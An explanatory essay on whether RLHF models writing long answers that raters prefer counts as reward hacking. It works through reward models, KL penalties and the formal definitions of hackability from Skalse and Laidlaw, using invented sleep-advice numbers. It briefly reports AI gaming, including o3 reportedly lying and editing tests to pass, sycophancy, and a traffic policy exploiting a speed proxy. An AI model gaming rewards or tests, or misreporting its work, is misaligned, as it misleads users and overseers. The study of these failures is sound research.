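# Which standard defines reward hacking when human raters prefer longer answers

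## How raters' preference for long answers reaches a trained model

In machine learning, reward hacking means raising a training score in a way that does badly on what the score is supposed to measure. Researchers apply the term to many behaviours of language models, including flattery, tampering with software tests, and giving a long answer, full of headings and bullet points, to a question that seemed to need three sentences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists verbosity first among its cases. The label is awkward for verbosity because the people whose ratings train these models often like long answers.

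Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to sleep better. One answer is 100 words long and covers keeping regular hours, avoiding coffee after lunch, making the bedroom dark and quiet, and seeing a doctor if the trouble lasts. Another is 600 words long, with headings for tonight, daily habits and the bedroom, a list under each, and a rule of thumb at the end. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) prints a similar but shorter pair for the same question: a single sentence from an early model, and an answer with headings and bullets that Lambert calls richer. A company has paid raters read both the 100-word and 600-word answers, and most of them sincerely prefer the longer one. If the company trains a model on such choices and the model starts to write 600-word answers, is that reward hacking?

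People who work on these systems have leaned both ways on whether a model's long answers are reward hacking. When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it listed as a limitation that the model was "often excessively verbose", and gave two causes. The first was that its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, which OpenAI called a bias in the data. The second was "well-known over-optimization issues", meaning that training had pushed too hard on an imperfect score. The second cause sounds like hacking, but the first sounds like learning what the trainers preferred. In *A Long Way To Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how much of the apparent benefit of this training is just length, but they also acknowledged that raters "may legitimately prefer longer and more informative outputs".

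### From choices to scores

Raters' preferences reach the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A well-documented early example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training method OpenAI reused for ChatGPT with small changes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes each step.

Training began with GPT-3, a model that had learned only to continue text. It then learned to imitate answers that hired contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. The result is the base policy. In this field, a "policy" is the model in training, seen as a rule for producing answers, and the base policy is that rule before anyone optimises it against ratings.

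Next, a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons. The training set for this step covered 33,000 prompts. The comparisons record which answer won but not why, so a rater who chose the long sleep answer for its advice about morning light produces the same data as one who chose it because it looked thorough.

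Ouyang and colleagues then trained a reward model on these pairs. A reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. To get from choices to numbers one needs an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

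Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are two answers to it, $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer $A$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater chooses $A$ over $B$. The right-hand side is the logistic function of $A$'s score minus $B$'s. It equals 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as $A$'s score rises above $B$'s. The score difference is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses $A$. If, for illustration, raters choose the long sleep answer 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3, and a reward model that fits them perfectly scores the long answer about 0.85 higher than the short one.

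Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. If raters choose long answers more often than short ones, and nothing else in the answers explains it, scoring long answers higher improves the fit. So a reward model can learn to favour length without any malfunction. Whether real reward models favour it by the right amount has to be tested empirically.

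The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices the same. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero. A score therefore measures how an answer compares with other answers, according to the people who compared them. It doesn't measure whether the answer is good enough, or good for anybody in particular.

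The raters in the training group also agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. To test whether a reward model would work for raters it had not learned from, Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of these new raters with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices were in the training data. These figures cover choices in general, not length specifically, but they suggest that reward models mostly learn preferences that raters share, rather than individual quirks.

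### From scores to behaviour

Human raters take no part in the last step. The policy writes answers to prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, without human labels), the reward model scores each answer, and an optimisation algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that scored well. Training at this step optimises only the score, which the literature calls a proxy because it stands in for something that nobody can measure directly at every step.

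Left to itself, the algorithm would chase high scores into strange territory, so designers add a penalty for leaving the base policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy may collapse into producing one high-scoring answer over and over. With the penalty, the quantity to maximise is

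$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}}\right)$$

The first term is the average score of the answers $y$ that the policy $\pi$ writes. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average, over the answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the base policy. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving, so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the base policy.

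This trade-off has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ gives each answer its old probability multiplied by the exponential of its score divided by $\beta$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof substitutes $\pi^*$ into the quantity above, which gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

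The sleep question shows how this affects a moderate preference. Suppose there are only two answers, the base policy writes the long one 10% of the time, and the reward model has copied the raters' 70% preference for it. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of the long answer rise by a factor of 7/3, and the policy writes it about 21% of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$, the factor is $(7/3)^5$, roughly 69, and the share is 88%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the share is 99.8%. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02, at which the short answer would almost never appear. Real training may not reach the optimum, and a real policy chooses among far more than two answers, so these percentages are not predictions. But the direction is right, and with a small $\beta$ almost no end user gets the short answer that three in ten raters preferred.

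Always writing the long answer is not by itself reward hacking, though some accounts of verbosity call it that. The reward model in this example copies the raters perfectly, and a policy that always writes the long answer wins 70% of its comparisons against the short one, which is the most that any mixture of the two can win. The policy never writes the short answer because it is trained to get the highest average score.

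Outside toy examples, answers do get longer. On WebGPT, a collection of questions with human ratings of the answers, Singhal and colleagues started from a model whose answers averaged 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and standard optimisation raised the average to 230. Raters' preference for length can also reach a model trained without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues' method fits the policy directly to the rated pairs, but it has the same optimum, with a score implicit in the policy's own probabilities. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text, but Lambert describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style, which includes length and formatting.

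### Whom the training serves

Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues name several groups whose wishes their procedure put into the model.

The contractors influenced the model because their demonstrations and choices are the data. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions, the setting of a paid job and the identity of the employer all influenced their preferences. The researchers, and through them OpenAI, also had an influence, because they wrote the rating instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. So did OpenAI's customers, because most of the prompts came from them. Ouyang and colleagues note that the customers' interests may conflict with those of their own end users, since a customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible,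 which is not necessarily what those people want. They do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. OpenAI likewise wrote, when announcing the model, that these influences do not guarantee alignment with any broader group.

Three of the four standards for judging the 600-word answer come from this account. They are whether the raters would choose it, whether it serves the interests of the end user who wanted to sleep, and whether it is what the designers meant to build. The designers are the people or company who select the data, write the instructions and decide what the model is for. The fourth standard is the reward model's score, taken as the measure of a good answer in its own right. The standard one adopts is the reference standard, and "does badly" in the definition of reward hacking means badly by that standard. Many researchers choose one without arguing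 for it. Wang and colleagues, for example, define the true objective as "what developers actually want".

The InstructGPT paper also contains a small case in which these standards conflict. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately, then listed the size and density of the ball, the material of the pumpkin and the distance between them before describing possible outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues count this among the model's simple mistakes, since the pumpkin would very likely explode. They suspect it happened partly because they had told the raters to reward epistemic humility. The raters may have tended to reward hedging, and the reward model learned that preference. If they are right, the raters followed their instructions, the reward model matched the raters' preference, and the policy produced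 what the reward model favored, but the designers still disliked the result.

The instructions for the final evaluations listed "not giving overly long or rambling answers" as one mark of a helpful answer. The instructions for the training data changed over the project and weighed some criteria differently, so this line may not have guided the choices that trained the model. A designer who wrote that line and a rater who sincerely found 600 words on sleep more helpful than 100 would disagree about the longer answer, even though both want answers to be helpful.

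From here on, we assume that the raters' preference is genuine: they have read both answers carefully, the layout has not misled them, and they would choose the same way tomorrow. We assume this because the problem is harder when raters are right about what they like. Real raters are sometimes hurried or swayed by presentation, but then the training data contain a mistake, the model repeats it, and few people would defend the outcome.

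Even when raters sincerely prefer an answer, end users may not, because the two groups judge answers in different situations. A rater is paid to compare two answers and then moves on to the next pair, while an end user sees one answer and has to do something with it. Ouyang and colleagues note that their contractors had not written the prompts and could not see the context in which an answer would appear, so they could misjudge what the user wanted. The designers may want an assistant that people find quick to use, or one that people find impressive. A reward model's ranking of answers can differ from what each of these groups wants, including the raters whose choices it learned from.

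## What the formal definitions of reward hacking require

The phrase "does badly by the reference standard" is loose, and researchers have tried to replace it with a mathematical definition. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) consider whether the proxy could ever rise while what it stands for falls. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider whether training on the proxy made the policy worse than it was before. The same long answer can count as reward hacking under one definition but not the other.

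Both papers deal with agents that act over many steps, such as robots and traffic controllers. A chatbot answering one question is a simpler case, because the whole answer counts as a single action. Write $P(y)$ for the proxy's score of an answer $y$, and $T(y)$ for its "true reward", which is this literature's name for the reference standard expressed as a number. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then the average over the answers it writes:

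$$J_P(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[P(y)], \qquad J_T(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[T(y)]$$

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The pair $P$ and $T$ is hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_P(\pi') > J_P(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_T(\pi') < J_T(\pi)$$

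Their first example is a cleaning robot in a house where a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth one point to the owner. If the robot earns points only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is incomplete but unhackable, because no plan that earns more points leaves the house worth less to the owner. If it earns points only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

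This condition compares two ways of scoring the same set of policies, whether or not training would reach the policies they rank differently. Skalse and colleagues chose it because nobody can reliably predict which policies an optimiser will pass through, and they acknowledge that a hackable pair is far from a guarantee of hacking. The condition is also symmetric, so swapping $P$ and $T$ does not change whether the pair is hackable. If raters' values and end users' interests form a hackable pair, the condition therefore does not determine which of them is the proxy.

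Their main theorem concerns the set of all stochastic policies, which covers every way of spreading probability over the answers. On that set, a pair of scorings is unhackable in only two cases. Either one scoring is constant, giving every policy the same value, or the two are equivalent, ranking all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract leaves out the equivalent pairs, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) repeats the shorter version. The omitted case matters more for verbosity because a reward model that copied the raters exactly would be equivalent to their preference.

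Ranking all policies alike is much harder than ranking all answers alike. In an invented example, a reward model scores a short, a medium and a long answer 4, 6 and 8, while the raters' own values are 4, 6 and 7. Both scales put the answers in the same order. A policy that always gives the medium answer averages 6 on both scales. A policy that gives the short answer 49% of the time and the long one 51% of the time averages 6.04 on the reward model's scale but only 5.53 on the raters'. The two scales therefore form a hackable pair, purely because the reward model scores the long answer one point too high.

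To see why this nearly always happens, picture the policies over three answers as a triangle with one answer at each corner. Because the average is linear in the probabilities, policies of equal value lie on straight parallel lines, and each scoring has its own set of lines. If the two sets run at different angles, moving in some direction raises the value on one scoring and lowers it on the other, and a small step in that direction produces the two policies the definition needs. Two non-constant scorings avoid this only if their lines coincide and their values rise in the same direction, which makes one scoring a stretched or shifted copy of the other. For longer tasks, Skalse and colleagues recover the straight lines by describing a policy through its visit counts, the discounted number of times it is expected to take each action in each situation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*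 (2026), a paper on agents that plan with a faulty model of their surroundings, reaches the same theorem by comparing the slopes of the two values.

The theorem still holds if the set contains only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Excluding odd mixtures like the 49/51 policy, where training is unlikely to end, therefore doesn't prevent hackability. With the same invented scores, suppose one policy gives the long answer 98.1% of the time and the short one 1.9% of the time, while another gives the long answer 96% of the time and the medium one 4% of the time. The first scores higher on the reward model, by 7.924 to 7.92, but the raters prefer the second, by 6.96 to 6.943. No end user would notice the difference between the policies, but the reversed ranking is enough to make the pair of reward functions hackable.

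Unhackable proxies are easier to find when the set of policies is finite. Suppose a model could only always give the short answer, always the medium one or always the long one, and raters valued these at 4, 6 and 8. A proxy that scored the medium and long answers equally would be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward and any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a small condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. A language model isn't confined to a finite set of policies, because training shifts its probabilities by small amounts.

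No real reward model matches any standard exactly, so practically every one is hackable, whether that standard is the raters', the end users' or the designers'. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It is useful for showing that a proxy carries no guarantee, but it can't by itself identify the cases in which long answers are a problem.

### When training leaves the policy worse off

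In a talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) said of hacking that "you kind of know it when you see it". His example was a boat in a racing game that kept crashing into a wall to collect points and never finished a lap. Defining hacking formally meant settling what makes a proxy reasonable and how badly the policy must do. The first requirement is easy to miss. If someone trains a policy on the true reward with its sign reversed, the true reward will fall, but this is hardly hacking because the target was a perverse choice.

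Laidlaw and colleagues use the base policy to settle both. First, the proxy must correlate with the true reward over the answers that the base policy writes:

$$\mathrm{Corr}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big(P(y), T(y)\big) = \rho > 0$$

Second, hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

$$J_T(\pi) < J_T(\pi_{\mathrm{base}})$$

The first condition reflects how people make proxies. They have a normal range of behaviour in mind, or collect ratings on it, and the proxy tracks what they care about within that range. The second condition is practical, because if optimisation made things worse, the designer might as well have kept the base policy.

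One of Laidlaw and colleagues' tests uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is negative total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary human driving. A policy trained on speed alone has the self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars behind the blockage wait indefinitely. The true reward falls from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,400. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern, in which the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below the base policy's, in simulations of pandemic policy and insulin dosing, in a small grid world, and in RLHF.

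The definition also leads to a guarantee. Let $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_T$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards over the base policy's answers. Then, for any policy that writes only answers the base policy could write,

$$\frac{J_T(\pi) - J_T(\pi_{\mathrm{base}})}{\sigma_T} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J_P(\pi) - J_P(\pi_{\mathrm{base}})}{\sigma_P} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}})}\right)$$

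$\chi^2$ is another measure of distance from the base policy. The usual Kullback-Leibler penalty averages the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities, while $\chi^2$ averages the ratio itself and subtracts one, so it grows much faster when the policy favours answers that the base policy rarely wrote. If the gain in the proxy outweighs the distance term, the true reward must have risen, even if nobody has measured it after training. In the RLHF test, the median true reward was 16.37 for the base policy, 9.16 after training with no penalty, 16.81 with the Kullback-Leibler penalty and 16.94 with $\chi^2$. Both penalties prevented hacking, and the difference between them is smaller than the variation between runs with the Kullback-Leibler penalty.

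### The long answer under four standards

The table below applies both definitions to the question about sleep, using invented numbers. The base policy gives the short and medium answers half the time each, and the optimised policy always gives the long one. The proxy is the reward model in every row, but the standard used as the true reward changes. The hackability column uses the definition from Skalse and colleagues, with all mixtures of the three answers allowed, and the last column uses the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues.

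| Source of the true reward | Short | Medium | Long | Base policy | Optimised policy | Is the proxy hackable? | Does hacking occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 8 | No | No |
| Raters | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 8 | No | No |
| End users' interests | 5 | 7 | 6.5 | 6 | 6.5 | Yes | No |
| Designers' intent | 5 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 4 | Yes | Yes |

Each standard has its own scale, so values can be compared only within a row. In every row, the medium answer is worth two points more than the short one, so the reward model correlates perfectly with all four standards on the answers that the base policy writes. The standards differ only in how the long answer, which the base policy never gives, compares with the other two.

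If the reward model is its own standard, only one verdict is possible, because a scoring can't conflict with itself. The raters' row has the same verdict only because this reward model matches the raters' preferences exactly.

If the true reward is the end users' interests, moving from the medium to the long answer raises the proxy from 6 to 8 and lowers the true reward from 7 to 6.5, so the proxy is hackable. But the long answer still serves users better than the base policy, which is worth 6 to them, so this is not reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. If the true reward is the designers' intent, the long answer is worth 4, less than both the medium answer and the base policy, so it meets both definitions.

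If only the raters' value for the long answer changes, from 8 to 4.5, they still prefer it to the short answer but now like the medium one best. The reward model still gives the long answer 8, so training still ends with the long answer, which the raters value at 4.5, below the 5 they still give the base policy. The proxy is now hackable by the raters' standard, and hacking has occurred.

A reward model could make a mistake this large if it learned only from comparisons of short and medium answers and had to extrapolate its score for a long one, but whether real reward models overshoot the raters in this way has to be measured. Smaller mistakes lead to different verdicts. If the raters valued the long answer at 5.5, the proxy would be hackable, but the policy would still beat the base policy's 5, so no hacking would have occurred. If they valued it at 7, the only conflicts would come from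 mixtures like the 49/51 policy. Clearing the model, even by the raters' own standard, therefore requires knowing how much they like the length that training produced, not just that they sincerely prefer longer answers to short ones.

### Whose reward is the true one

Both definitions contain a symbol for the true reward, but neither specifies whose reward it is. In the surrounding text, Skalse and colleagues write of aligning systems with their users' intentions, and later of broad human values, while Laidlaw and colleagues refer in their introduction to the system designer's intent. None of the proofs depends on these phrases, so every theorem still holds if the raters replace the designer.

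Other papers specify the true reward in different ways, often without noting that they are adding to the formal definition. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes hacking as a departure from the designer's original goals, then cites the definition by Skalse and colleagues, which mentions no designer. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, the true reward is what the user privately has in mind, and the proxy is the prompt the user typed. Under that definition, a model could hack a request with no reward model involved, for example by answering "how do I sleep better?" exhaustively when the user wanted one thing to try tonight. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) treats the true reward as the unobservable objective of a human stakeholder, who wrote the proxy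 and then corrects it by comparing examples.

The true reward has to be more than a ranking. Both definitions compare averages, so the distances between the values matter, as the raters' 7 and 8 for the long answer showed. For raters, the Bradley-Terry model estimates these distances from how often they choose one answer over another. There is no standard method for end users' interests or designers' intent, so somebody would have to design and defend the measurements behind the 6.5 and the 4 in the table.

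The RLHF experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues shows how much depends on the choice of true reward. They had no direct access to a true reward for text, so they used a large reward model in its place and a smaller one as the proxy. In their other realistic environments, they also trained a policy directly on the true reward to see how good a policy could get. They left this out for RLHF because they had found that the large model could be hacked too, with enough optimisation. Calling that hacking requires a further standard by which the answers the large model scores highest are bad. The experiment therefore supports the definition as an account of how a smaller model's scores diverge from a larger model's, but it leaves open whether the larger model's scores should count as the true reward.

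### How bad is bad enough

Even people who agree to judge by the end users' interests could disagree about the 6.5, because their judgment also depends on what they compare it with.

The strictest comparison is with the best policy available. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a proxy misspecified if optimising it yields less true reward than optimising the true reward. The best policy for the users in the table always gives the medium answer and is worth 7, so the reward model is misspecified by this definition. Many complaints about verbosity seem to rest on the same comparison. A person who finds 600 words on sleep annoying is thinking of the more concise answer the model could have written, and has probably never seen the base policy's answer.

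The other extreme is to compare the long answer with no answer at all. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) draw the line between benefit and harm at what would have happened without the system. If having no answer is worth 2 to the user (another invented number), the long answer is clearly beneficial. Marklund and colleagues focus on disasters, but their criticism of the earlier definitions also applies to small harms. They point out that showing a pair is hackable doesn't establish whether the resulting policy is harmful. A policy that falls below the base policy may still do good if the base policy was good, and a single cut-off can't separate a slight shortfall from a severe one.

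Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring a conflict unless the true values differ by more than some margin, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a similar margin for faulty models of the environment. With a margin of one point, and among policies that always give the same answer, the reward model would not be hackable when judged by the users' interests, because switching from the medium answer to the long one loses only half a point. It would still be hackable when judged by the designers' intent, because the same switch loses three points.

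Other definitions depend on how scores change during training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a rise in the proxy together with a fall in independently assessed performance, from one step to the next, as a sign of over-optimisation. If training first moved the policy from the base mixture to the medium answer and then to the long one, the users' value would go from 6 to 7 to 6.5, and the sign would appear at the second step. If training moved the policy straight to the long answer, the value would go from 6 to 6.5 and no sign would appear, although the final policy is the same. According to the paper, this test misses some kinds of hacking.

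*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead defines hacking as any case where the proxy's score for an action greatly exceeds the true reward. This definition works poorly for reward models trained on comparisons because their zero point is arbitrary. Adding ten to every score would make the scores of all three answers in the table gross overestimates.

Whether a policy counts as reward hacking also depends on the base policy it is compared with. The users' row is not a case of hacking because the base policy gives the short answer, which serves users worst, half the time. If it gave the short answer only 10% of the time and the medium one otherwise, it would be worth 6.8 to them, and the same optimised policy, at 6.5, would count as hacking. The result changes when the share of short answers drops below a quarter. A company that improves its base policy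 can therefore cause its final model to meet the definition of reward hacking, even if that model's answers stay the same.

Averaging over prompts can also hide losses. For example, long answers might be one point worse for users than the base policy's answers on quick factual questions and two points better on open-ended ones. If each kind makes up half of the prompts, the average rises by half a point, so this doesn't count as hacking, even though half of the questions get a worse answer.

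Changing the base policy can also change whether the reward model counts as a proxy. Suppose the base policy gives the short, medium and long answers a third of the time each. The reward model's correlation with the users' interests is then about 0.72, so the guarantee applies. Under it, the users gain at least 0.29 points if the policy always gives the long answer, and the actual gain is 0.33. The correlation with the designers' intent is about −0.33, so by that standard the reward model no longer meets the first condition of Laidlaw and colleagues, even though the optimised policy still scores worse than the base policy, 4 against 5.33. The designers get the same unwanted long answers as before, but the fault is now that the policy was trained on a reward that was negatively correlated with their intent from the start.

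## The reward model or the raters as the standard

If the reward model's score is the standard, the policy that always gave the 600-word answer about sleep was not reward hacking. The same is true if the raters' preference is the standard, provided the reward model had copied that preference exactly. Hardly anyone would defend the score as the only standard. Deferring to the raters is much more plausible, and anyone who calls long answers reward hacking has to explain why the raters' judgment doesn't decide the question.

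### The score as its own standard

A forum post, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, treats hacking as a joint property of a trained model $M$, the reward $R$ it trained on, and a true reward $R'$. If $R'$ is the same as $R$, hacking is impossible by definition.

This view correctly places the fault in how answers are rated and scored. Google DeepMind (2020) defines specification gaming, a near-synonym of reward hacking, as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its example is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. The algorithm that trains a policy has access only to the scores, so if it finds a long answer that scores higher, it has worked. Someone who wants shorter answers has to change the comparisons, the rating instructions or the score, because the policy contains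 no separate misbehaviour to correct.

But the reward model's score can't be the only standard, because then anything that raises the score counts as an improvement. Suppose a bug makes the reward model add ten points to any answer containing the word "pillow". The policy learns to put the word in its answers, and the answers score well even though the raters dislike them. If the company then trains a second reward model on the same rater choices without the bug, the same answers score badly. We can call the first model buggy only by comparing its scores with something else.

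### A second reward model as the standard

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers who study how proxies fail often use a second, larger reward model as the true reward, as Laidlaw and colleagues did. The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They replaced the human raters with a "gold" model, a reward model from the InstructGPT project with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies.

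They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a penalty for leaving the base policy. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the base policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Write $d$ for the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the base policy, and set the base policy's gold score to zero. The gold score then followed

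$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted what happened up to $n = 60{,}000$.

A falling gold score is not enough to meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of hacking, since the policy may still be better than the base policy. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$, so the divergence has to grow fourfold after the peak before the policy becomes worse than the base policy. For reinforcement learning, it has to grow by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4.

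Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion, and their largest dataset has 300,000 comparisons. They find that the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

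$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence that the designers allow. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so it raises the ceiling by only about 41%, and only if $K$ grows too. If $K$ grows faster than $\log M$, the extra optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

These experiments measure how far a proxy departs from its gold model, so they can't detect a fault that the two share. The gold model in the 2022 experiment was trained on judgments from the InstructGPT raters, so if those raters preferred long answers, it probably scores them higher too. A policy that became long-winded would then gain gold score, and the experiment would record an improvement. Length would lower the gold score only once the proxy rewarded it more than the gold model did. Larger proxies and more data bring the proxy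 closer to the gold model, so they should correct only the part of the proxy's length bias that exceeds the gold model's.

Gao and colleagues discuss length as an example of how proxies fail. If longer answers are always better in the comparisons a proxy is trained on, it may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, although past some length the extra words stop helping. In a footnote, they report seeing optimised policies write very long answers "even when a short answer would be preferred". They don't specify who would prefer the short answer, but it can't be the proxy that had rewarded the long one. They also acknowledge that their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people intended.

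### What a long answer has to score highly on

Even someone who rejects the score as a standard needs it to define hacking. In a 2025 entry in *steve2152's Shortform* (Byrnes, 2019), a running page of notes, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defined reward hacking as getting a high reward "via strategies that were not desired by whoever set up the RL reward". People were using the term for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, when it lied or cheated while working for customers, for example by editing the tests a program had to pass. Byrnes objected that a deployed model receives no reward, so it has nothing to hack. Hacking during training may have caused the cheating, but a customer can't confirm that from the output.

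Under this rule, "reward hacking" can describe only the training that produced a 600-word answer, not the answer a user receives. Even then, the term applies only if long answers scored higher during that training.

A commenter called Kei replied that people commonly use "reward hacking" for any undesired behaviour that scores highly on an evaluation, whether or not the evaluation was part of training. Byrnes then asked what objective a model scores highly on when a customer writes "Please debug the code. Don't cheat." and the model deletes the tests, which fails the request on any reading. Kei granted that the proxy is often undefined in ordinary prompting, and suggested that the nearest thing to one is whether the person thinks the model did what they wanted. By that standard, the long answer about sleep games the request only if the reader wrongly thinks it did the job. A reader who wanted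 a thorough answer and got one has no complaint. Kei was still hesitant to use the term when nobody is running an evaluation.

In the same entry Byrnes argued that sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree, isn't reward hacking "unless the average user doesn't like sycophancy", even if it came from training on users' reactions. He guessed that the average user likes quite a lot of it. By the same argument, long answers that raters like wouldn't be reward hacking either. But the argument follows from his definition only if we also assume that whoever set up the reward wanted whatever people liked. A company that collected ratings to get useful answers might dislike the answers that resulted, and it could accept Byrnes's definition and still call them reward hacking.

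### The case for deferring to the raters

The reward model exists to predict the raters' choices, so the method already treats the raters as the standard. Unlike the score, their choices can also show that a policy is reward hacking, as they would in the earlier example where the reward model overrated the long answer.

The raters are also the only people whose judgment anyone collected. They read both answers to the question about sleep and chose one, but nobody asked the end users. The designers' intent may amount to a line about rambling in an instruction document. A researcher who overrules the raters because 600 words seems too many is putting one reader's taste ahead of thousands of recorded choices.

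Some researchers overrule the raters without defending the decision. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe reward hacking as raising the score without learning "the true human preferences", and give length as a particularly common form of it. They attribute this to human raters who "disproportionately favor longer outputs". But if humans prefer longer outputs, a reward model that favours length has learned a human preference. "Disproportionately" implies a measure of quality other than the raters' choices. Zhao and colleagues mention imperfect rating criteria and annotators of uneven quality, which would make the preference a mistake, but this explanation doesn't apply if the preference is genuine.

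Zhao and colleagues also report that their corrected reward model predicted the human choices slightly less well overall. It did worse on pairs where raters had chosen the longer answer, which made up 58% of the test set, and better on the rest. The researchers see this as the loss of length as a shortcut. That is fair if raters chose the long answers for their content and the length was incidental, but if they wanted the length, the corrected model has become worse at its task of predicting their choices.

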